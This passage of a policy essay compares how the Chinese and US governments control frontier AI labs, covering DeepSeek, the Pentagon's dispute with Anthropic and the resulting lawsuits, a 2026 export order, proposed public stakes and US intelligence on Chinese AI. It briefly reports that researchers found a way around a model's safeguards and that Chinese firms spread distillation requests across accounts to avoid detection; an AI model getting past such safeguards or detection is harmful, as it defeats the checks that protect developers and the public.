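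The state's most detailed controls apply to models that Chinese people use. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Testers check the model's answers for banned content, including anything that undermines the socialist system. The technical standard requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

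These rules do not apply to models that a company does not offer to the public in China. A lab could train a far more capable system, use it for its own research and never submit it for registration. Registration therefore gives Beijing influence over chatbots' answers about politics, but much less over whether a lab builds AGI. It could not substitute for inspectors inside the lab, or for a rule requiring developers to report very capable models before they finish training them.

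### Limits on Beijing's control

Liang's voting control limits the state's power over ordinary business decisions. Officials cannot use their shares to replace him, sell the company or make it concentrate on products for factories. He can spend DeepSeek's money on AGI even if Beijing would prefer practical applications. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips after its training runs on Huawei's failed, which suggests that the government will sometimes let a lab ignore its wishes when the alternative is a worse model.

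Using the stronger powers harms China's own technology sector. Officials stopped Ant's listing, and in 2021 they investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it began trading in New York, eventually forcing it off the exchange. Gordon writes that the two cases chilled the sector for years. The government needs founders to take risks, and it can't treat many of them this way without discouraging the rest. It also can't easily replace the people who know how to train a frontier model, and a researcher forced to stay in China may still choose to work on something else.

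Companies can sometimes leave China before anyone stops them. Manus operated largely outside China for more than a year, from its move to Singapore until the August settlement, although its founders eventually lost their freedom to travel. The travel controls would also be harder to enforce on the several thousand researchers in China's wider AI industry than on a few dozen people at DeepSeek.

Open-weight models most clearly limit Beijing's control, because it cannot recall them and developers abroad can change them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Developers abroad can keep using that version whatever happens to DeepSeek, and the Chinese regulator has no authority over its answers.

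After publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek still has its staff, most of its training data and whatever it has learned from failed experiments, so Beijing can influence the next model through the people who will build it. Beijing can also stop a release in advance through the registration process for open models, and the October draft could make permission harder to get. By allowing open weights, Beijing has probably given up control of today's models, but this is weak evidence that it would let a lab publish a system it considered decisive.

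### Military access

The Chinese military does not need special access to use an open-weight model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a tool for military intelligence from an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce this once the researchers had the model. Chinese models are at least as easy to get. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology.

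American officials have accused the labs of more active help. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist for supporting China's military modernisation, which Zhipu disputed. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly assisted military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the military and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records. A mention in a tender may only mean that a contractor planned to install a free model, so the records are much better evidence that the military wants DeepSeek's models than that DeepSeek works for the military.

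There is little public evidence on whether the Chinese military sees models before release or receives versions that others cannot get. As long as Chinese labs publish their best work soon after finishing it, the military loses only a little time by waiting. If Beijing persuaded the labs to stop publishing, private access would become far more valuable, and outsiders would find it much harder to tell who had it.

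## Who controls the results in the United States?

The leading American labs keep their best models closed, so the US military can't download them the way the Chinese military can download DeepSeek's. It has to buy access from private companies, which can refuse its terms, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The government then tried to shut Anthropic out of federal and defence work, and the lawsuits that followed are the best evidence so far of how much control a privately owned lab keeps over its models.

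### Anthropic's two conditions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic let the military use Claude for some purposes it forbids ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a person deciding.

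Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not change a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two bans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, because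 they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

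Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. It was worth at most about $100 million a year, and the company's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion by May, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

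### Who should decide how the military uses a model

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that a developer knows where its own model fails and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies already buy Americans' location records from data brokers, for example, and a capable model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

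Hegseth answered that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto as well. Michael supported this with two incidents. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

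The phone call is the Pentagon's stronger example, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. But the call was about exceptions to two narrow bans, and the judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a say in other operations.

Hegseth's rule would let the executive branch decide what counts as lawful, often in secret, where courts and voters can't easily check. Amodei's would give part of that decision to a businessman nobody elected. One company's refusal may not change much, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that agreement were "safety theater".

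### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a fair chance to respond.

Lin also found that the designation did not fit the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought this hard to believe, because officials had kept negotiating after the designation and were discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but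 found that everything it had done beyond that was illegal.

Anthropic lost its challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress sends all such challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use, and Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that it doesn't require a bad motive. Even if Anthropic has no hidden switch, it shapes every new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of its views on regulation.

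The two decisions don't formally conflict, since the appeals court accepted that Lin might be right about the narrower law. But Anthropic's defeat means the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to every other lab, because they all shape their models through training. At the May hearing, Katsas and Neomi Rao, both in the majority, emphasized AI's unpredictability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Competitors' models are unpredictable too. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

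On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

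### How an export order shut down two models

Another part of the government temporarily stopped Anthropic from selling its best models, without using a contract or a lawsuit. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

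The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement published by MLex (2026). This raised the possibility that foreign intelligence services could use the model to break into computer systems. Two weeks later Lutnick let "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models.

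The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

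Officials also got OpenAI to delay the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model in late June by asking, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Earlier that month, Trump had signed an order inviting labs to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. The review was voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic switch off its best products and had good reason to cooperate.

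The June order is stronger evidence of government power than the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic could lose its military business and keep operating, whereas an export order can cut a lab off from all its foreign customers and some of its researchers at once. A court might eventually find such an order illegal, but a lab in a close race could lose its lead while it waited for the ruling.

### Other powers over the labs

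The Defense Production Act has milder uses than the one Hegseth threatened. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report very large training runs, a requirement Trump cancelled in January 2025. Its best-known power lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which is how the USCC's proposed DX rating would have worked. Whether the act could make a company change its product is much less clear. The regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not sell, or from a buyer who rejects its usual terms. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude without the two bans, but Hegseth chose the other threat, so no court had to rule on the question.

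Security clearances give officials influence over labs that want classified work. Anthropic spent 18 months getting a top-secret clearance for its facilities. A cleared company has to limit foreign ownership and influence, and staff who handle secrets need their own clearances, which normally go only to citizens. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that judges should rarely second-guess decisions about individual clearances. A lab could avoid this influence by giving up classified contracts, but it would leave that work to its competitors.

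The United States has a review process like the one that undid the Manus sale. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, examines foreign purchases for security risks, and the president can block or reverse them. In 2019 the committee got Kunlun, a Chinese company that had bought the dating app Grindr, to agree to sell it. State-backed funds from the Gulf have nonetheless bought small stakes in American labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

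Compulsory purchase would let the government take a lab outright if it paid just compensation, which a court would set if the two sides could not agree. The government would also have to pay if it took only the weights and research secrets, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. But it is harder for a company to stop a lawful taking than to get paid for it afterwards.

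The president's emergency powers are broad but poorly suited to taking control of AI labs. A 1977 law lets the president, after declaring an emergency, block transactions that involve foreign interests. He could use it to stop a foreign investment, but not to take over an American-owned company. A 1934 law lets him take control of communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Government lawyers might argue that this covers a data centre, but that would be a new interpretation. Presidents have needed the support of Congress for anything bigger since the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952.

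### Talks about public stakes

In June 2026, politicians also began to discuss whether the government should own part of the labs. The proposals have different purposes, and most would give the government money without much say.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, collect dividends, vote and take board seats. Ma reports that Sanders wants the government to be able to block decisions that would harm Americans.

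With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a shareholder resolution but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. Owning half the shares may not give the fund half the votes. Google's founders control its parent company, Alphabet, through special shares that carry extra votes. At OpenAI a non-profit foundation appoints the board, and at Anthropic a trust can choose most of the directors. Sanders's bill would have to override such arrangements to give the public the control he describes.

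Trump made a vaguer proposal to reporters on 5 June, saying that the public could become a partner in the companies and share in their success, and that this would make people like AI more. The public would receive income, perhaps as payments to households, but he did not ask for voting rights. Lichtenberg cites an estimate from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, that Trump's administration already holds stakes in about 20 companies. Some are "golden shares", like Beijing's in ByteDance. The one in US Steel brings in no income but lets the president stop the company from moving its headquarters.

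OpenAI's proposal is also about income. Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and wanted its American competitors to do the same, though Reuters could not confirm the report. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a plan to donate 1% to 5% to a fund that would share its returns with citizens. Even with full voting rights, a 5% holder could not outvote the other shareholders. The donation might still help OpenAI, since a government that owned shares would lose money if it regulated the company harshly.

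David Sacks doesn't want the government to have votes in the labs or income from them. He expects government ownership to merge corporate and state power, and he thinks a central government AI would be worse than a central bank digital currency, which many conservatives already fear. He blames the labs' leaders for making Sanders's plan popular by predicting huge job losses. His fear of political control applies more to Sanders's board seats than to a small fund that only collects dividends. But the export order did not depend on ownership, so keeping the labs private would not prevent corporate and state power from merging.

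Neither the White House nor OpenAI has announced an agreement since July, and Sanders's bill has not become law. The government still owns no part of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The soft nationalisation forecast

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis predicted much of this in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the first full statement of the idea. They thought the government was unlikely to merge the labs into one public project because the industry was too big and the legal and political obstacles were too great. They expected officials to increase control gradually as national security concerns grew, using whichever powers they needed, and to take over the labs completely only as a last resort.

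Their main forecast has held up well. Two years later there is no national AGI project, but the government has used procurement law and export controls against a leading lab and influenced when another released its model. The June order is close to what they described, since officials responded to a specific security scare with an existing power.

Control has not grown as steadily as the forecast suggests. Lutnick withdrew his order within three weeks, and Lin ruled against much of the Pentagon's campaign. The designation also pushed Anthropic away from the military, although a government seeking control of frontier AI would want its best developers closer. National security is also only part of the motive for control. The talk of public stakes, which OpenAI itself encouraged, came largely from anger about jobs and inequality.

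### What a seized lab would be worth

If the government took over an AI lab, it could run the lab's trained models on the first day, but it might lose much of the lab's value. Anthropic, for example, can't update a Claude model the way a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace it, and the people who know how to do that could resign. The Constitution bans involuntary servitude, so the government couldn't make them stay.

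After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had full legal authority over the company, but that would have meant little if nearly everyone had left. However, the employees had unusually good alternatives because Microsoft had promised them jobs.

Written records don't solve the problem, even for a government that already owns everything. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons programme found that it could no longer make a warhead material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and most of the experts had retired or left. Recovering the method took years and tens of millions of dollars. Training a frontier model also depends on judgement that people learn by doing it, such as which failures to ignore and which are reason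 to stop an expensive run.

A seizure would have to succeed quickly to be worthwhile, because an American programme that lost a year to resignations could also lose the lead over China. The danger would be smaller if the government seized only one lab, but researchers who resigned could then join the others. If it seized all the labs at once, researchers would have fewer places to go, although many of the best are foreign citizens who could work abroad.

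Some researchers might stay if the government seized an AI company. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project out of patriotism and fear of Germany, and a government that kept the same managers and salaries would lose fewer people. Departures would also matter less if AI systems came to do most of the research, because the government would then be seizing much of the workforce along with the computers.

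The loss of know-how is a good reason for a government not to seize a lab, but it does little to protect the lab from milder forms of control. Contracts and licences leave the staff, managers and investors in place, so they are more useful than seizure to officials who want a lab to keep producing better models. Beijing has treated DeepSeek in much the same way.

### The two countries compared

| | United States | China |
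|---|---|---|
| Equity | No federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic; about 20 stakes in other companies | State investors hold roughly 5% of DeepSeek |
| Votes | None in OpenAI or Anthropic; Sanders's bill would create them | Less than 1% at DeepSeek; a 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary came with a board seat |
| Staff movement | Staff can resign and travel; the June order briefly kept foreign employees from using two models | Some labs collect researchers' passports, and officials can stop people leaving the country |
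| Foreign investment | CFIUS reviews purchases, and the president can block or reverse them; Gulf funds hold small stakes | Officials reversed the sale of Manus and told several labs to refuse American money without clearance |
| Access for the military | Through contracts; a lab can refuse, but may lose its defence business | Free use of open-weight models; security laws might compel further help |
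| Recourse to courts | Labs can sue the government and sometimes win, but a case can take many months | Security-review decisions on foreign investment are final by law |

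## What US intelligence knows about China's AI

American officials can ask OpenAI or Anthropic what they are working on, but they depend on spies, intercepted messages, satellite photographs and Chinese publications to learn about DeepSeek or a possible secret state project. The intelligence agencies have publicly said a lot about Chinese companies copying American models but very little about how close China is to AGI.

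### The annual threat assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, publishes an unclassified summary of threats every year. Its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) said that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies use "almost certainly" for a probability of roughly 95% to 99%. Here it applied to the strategy's existence, and the report included no estimate of the strategy's chance of success.

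A year later, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and stated that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". This time the assessment used no word of probability. Analysts usually omit such words when they treat something as fact, so the change probably doesn't mean they had become less sure.

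| | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's aim | Most influential AI power by 2030 | Global AI leader by 2030 |
| Stated confidence | "Almost certainly" | None given |
| Sources of Chinese progress | State and private money, foreign partnerships, recruitment, theft | Talent, data, government funding, foreign partnerships |
| Uses of AI in China | Surveillance, smart cities, health care, science, weapons | Adoption "at scale" at home and abroad |
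| Chinese chips | Some advanced chips, but trouble making good ones in large numbers | No judgement of their quality |
| AGI | Not mentioned in the China chapter | Not mentioned in the AI section |

In 2025, US intelligence analysts covered AI mainly as one of several Chinese technologies. In 2026, they gave it its own section, ahead of the chapters on particular countries, and warned that people must keep control of AI systems. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that they barely mentioned AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024.

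Neither assessment does much to settle the dispute between Johnson and Chan over whether Beijing wants AGI. "Leadership" could mean the best models, the most users or the largest exports, and China could achieve the last two without AGI. The 2030 date was already public, since the State Council set it as a goal in 2017. ODNI offers policymakers more detail in classified briefings, so the agencies may know much more than they publish, but the judgement that China is racing to AGI does not appear in either document's passages on Chinese AI.

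### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They made the most serious accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and also named MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, according to RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026).

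CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes evidence that Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since late 2024. According to this evidence, DeepSeek used four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini and one of Grok to produce training data for R1 and another model, and Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3. The companies reportedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) reports that they also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

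This is good evidence that the companies used American models extensively. But the agencies also said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Records of accounts and requests can't establish that, because they don't show how much the answers improved the Chinese models. The agencies may have secret evidence about what happened inside the labs, but they would have to release it to settle the argument.

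Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Kyle Chan gave Congress examples of Chinese work that distillation does not easily explain. DeepSeek designed a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long texts, which Zhipu and others adopted, and Moonshot built a different design that can handle a million tokens at once.

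White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in April that distilled models might not keep their abilities over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If American companies learn to block most distillation, how quickly Chinese models improve afterwards will be a useful test of how much they depended on it.

The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop describes a practice that leaders tacitly encouraged but did not direct. Awareness does not show that Beijing ordered the activity, so the advisory supports the case for tighter security at American labs much more than the claim that a single state programme is pursuing AGI.

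China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the ministry had claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Prothom Alo, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). The commerce ministry mostly argues that distillation is normal, which does little to show that it didn't happen.

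### The CIA's briefings for American labs

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had begun sharing top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI with leading American developers. One current and two former officials confirmed the programme. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the agency had set up a new unit to run the programme, according to one of the former officials. The briefings cover China's AI strategy, where its developers are advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are trying to get.

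Two of the officials said the briefings went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company. The Post could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the material was. The CIA declined to comment, and none of the companies confirmed taking part. The current official said Congress knew about the arrangement.

China's foreign ministry said the next day that it was "gravely concerned". Stan (2026) reports in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* that the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused American intelligence agencies of stealing other countries' trade secrets and treating ordinary competition as a security issue. American officials have for decades accused China of stealing trade secrets.

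US agencies have helped private companies before. During the Cold War the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, but those contractors were building weapons for the US government. The agencies also warn companies about hackers, which helps the companies protect what they already have. In April the White House promised AI companies similar warnings about foreign attempts to distil their models, according to ASIS International.

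Intelligence about a rival's research can help a company build something new. If OpenAI learned that a Chinese lab's new method worked, it would know the method was worth trying, even without the details. Companies with such intelligence would gain the kind of advantage Aschenbrenner feared China would get from stealing American research, and they could use it in commercial products.

In 2014, Barack Obama banned the collection of intelligence to give American companies an advantage, after failing to persuade China to stop its own industrial spying. Joe Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance repeated that collecting foreign trade secrets for this purpose was not legitimate. The CIA would not say how its briefings fit with that order. Its lawyers could argue that the agency collects the information to protect national security and any commercial benefit is a side effect. That argument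 is easier to accept for a general account of Chinese strategy than for the details of DeepSeek's next model.

If the CIA briefs only five companies, it gives them an advantage over American start-ups. Anthropic may be receiving top-secret intelligence from one agency while the Pentagon calls it a supply-chain risk. The companies also use fear of China to argue for favourable policies, and the public can't check what they heard in secret briefings. But their engineers may understand Chinese research better than many intelligence officers do, and could improve the government's assessments by telling the CIA when a supposed breakthrough makes no technical sense.

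### What outsiders can see

Chips and electricity are the easiest to track. Analysts can compare customs records with the output of chip factories, photograph data centres from space, and estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment and electrical connections. They can use these figures to estimate the largest model a lab could have trained. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 calculations a second could do about 3.5 × 10^26 calculations in 100 days at 40% efficiency.

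That figure is only a ceiling, because the lab might be using the same chips to answer customers' questions. It also doesn't account for the quality of the lab's methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that researchers were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A Chinese lab with a secret eight-month lead in methods could therefore match a rival with twice as much computing power, and satellite images would not reveal that lead.

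Papers and patents reveal some of China's AI methods. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. Hannas and Chang also used public Chinese documents to study BIGAI and the Wuhan simulator. But researchers may keep their best ideas secret or exaggerate their results to win grants.

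A released model is better evidence, since American testers can measure what it does. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute used such public comparisons when he told a congressional hearing that China was generally considered about seven months behind, as reported in AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. But a lab decides what to release and when, so if DeepSeek kept a much better model for its own researchers, public tests would understate its progress.

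Secret programmes and intentions are even harder to assess. An AGI project inside existing data centres would require few new buildings or purchases that analysts could detect. A spy who obtained an official plan still would not know whether ministries would fund it or whether Xi would later change his mind. The plan's wording on AGI could also be as ambiguous as that of the published plans.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

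Uncertainty about a rival's weapons has led the United States to overestimate them before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it controlled in Czechoslovakia. The warning was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and nobody outside could be sure what they were doing.

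But by 1942, German officials had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. They kept a small research effort that cost roughly $2 million, about a thousandth of what the Americans spent. The German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which a team in Chicago had done in December 1942. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large-scale bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that conclusion. In February 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for German reactor experiments, and eighteen people died.

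In November 1944 an American scientific mission found German papers in Strasbourg that confirmed how little progress Germany had made towards a bomb. The discovery removed the original reason for the Manhattan Project, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because Germany had no bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States used the weapons against Japan, which had never been close to building one. By then the programme had its own momentum, and the government had found other uses for the bomb.

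The missile gap began with another real achievement. In October 1957 the Soviet Union used a new long-range rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles by about 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the supposed American lag an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

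American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union that August. The first successful mission covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 missiles, but the Soviets had four. Analysts had worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Soviet leaders would build that many. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting. But the missile was so expensive and slow to fuel that the Soviets built very few.

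Kennedy's officials soon learned that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles, but the United States still expanded its forces and eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness. The American buildup also helped push it to build so many long-range missiles that it overtook the United States around 1970.

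An analyst could make the same mistake with Chinese AI by counting the country's chips, working out the largest model they could train, and assuming that Beijing has ordered someone to train it. Chan's evidence about chip imports matters because it concerns what Beijing has chosen to do with its resources.

### Surprises in the other direction

Intelligence agencies can just as easily underestimate a rival. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA judged that the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953. The forecast was wrong by almost four years, but American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, so the government knew about the test within weeks. The shock helped persuade President Truman to order work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

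A breakthrough in AI might not leave any physical evidence. A lab could train a far better model, use it to speed up its own research and say nothing for months. The United States might find out only when the Chinese government used the system, and by then it could be too late to copy or steal it. This danger is a good reason to spend more on intelligence, but it doesn't justify assuming that a breakthrough has already happened.

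The reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 shows that people can be surprised by a development that was never secret. The company released R1 on 20 January. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. But DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November and published a detailed paper on V3, the model underlying R1, in December, so anyone who read Chinese AI research closely could have expected R1.

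Many people also misunderstood the figure that caused the most alarm, the roughly $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek calculated it from 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, and said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. People nevertheless compared it with American labs' total budgets, which made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was. After giving DeepSeek too little attention, Washington now exaggerated its achievement.

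The share price is evidence of what investors had overlooked, but not of what the intelligence agencies knew. Private companies had seen some warning signs. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. A government that regularly exchanged information with Microsoft and OpenAI might have understood DeepSeek's progress and some of its methods before investors did.

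### Proposals for better tracking

The cheapest improvement would be to read more of what China publishes. In 2020 Hannas and three CSET colleagues proposed a national centre to collect, translate and analyse foreign scientific work. China has run such a system for decades. Such a centre would have been well suited to noticing DeepSeek, and outside researchers could check its conclusions because it would use public material. It would be much less useful for tracking a lab that had stopped publishing.

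The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign frontier AI projects and share what they learned with the Energy Department and CAISI, among others. This would bring in people who know how to run large computers and test models. The plan also called for regular comparisons of how far American and rival militaries and spy agencies have adopted AI, because adoption may matter more in a crisis than having the best chatbot. The September advisory recommended closer information-sharing with companies and allies. This would help most with distillation, since the companies can see suspicious accounts and the agencies may know who is behind them.

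Better records of where chips go would make compute estimates more reliable. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This could expose smuggling, but it would not cover Huawei's chips, which will matter more as Chinese production grows.

Knowing more about China's AI would not necessarily make the race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams can take greater risks once they learn that a rival is close behind. But officials are already acting on guesses about China, and a wrong guess could frighten them more than the truth would.

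ODNI could also make its public judgements easier to test. It could publish the probabilities that Beijing has a centrally funded AGI programme and that a Chinese lab will match the best American model within a year, instead of a general statement about AI leadership. It could list the evidence that would change each estimate, such as a sudden transfer of chips to one lab, and name any agency that disagreed. CAISI's tests could then show whether the forecast about Chinese models was right. The estimate about a Beijing programme would be harder to check, but Congress would at least know how sure the analysts were before funding a response.

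## How the argument from China shapes US policy

American politicians have cited the danger of China winning the AI race to justify deregulation, a national science programme, limits on chip exports and exceptions to those limits. US intelligence agencies, however, have published no judgement that Beijing is racing to AGI. Some of these policies were responses to China's actions, and officials would have had no reason to adopt them otherwise. Others already had supporters, who used China as an additional argument for them.

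### The AI Action Plan

President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

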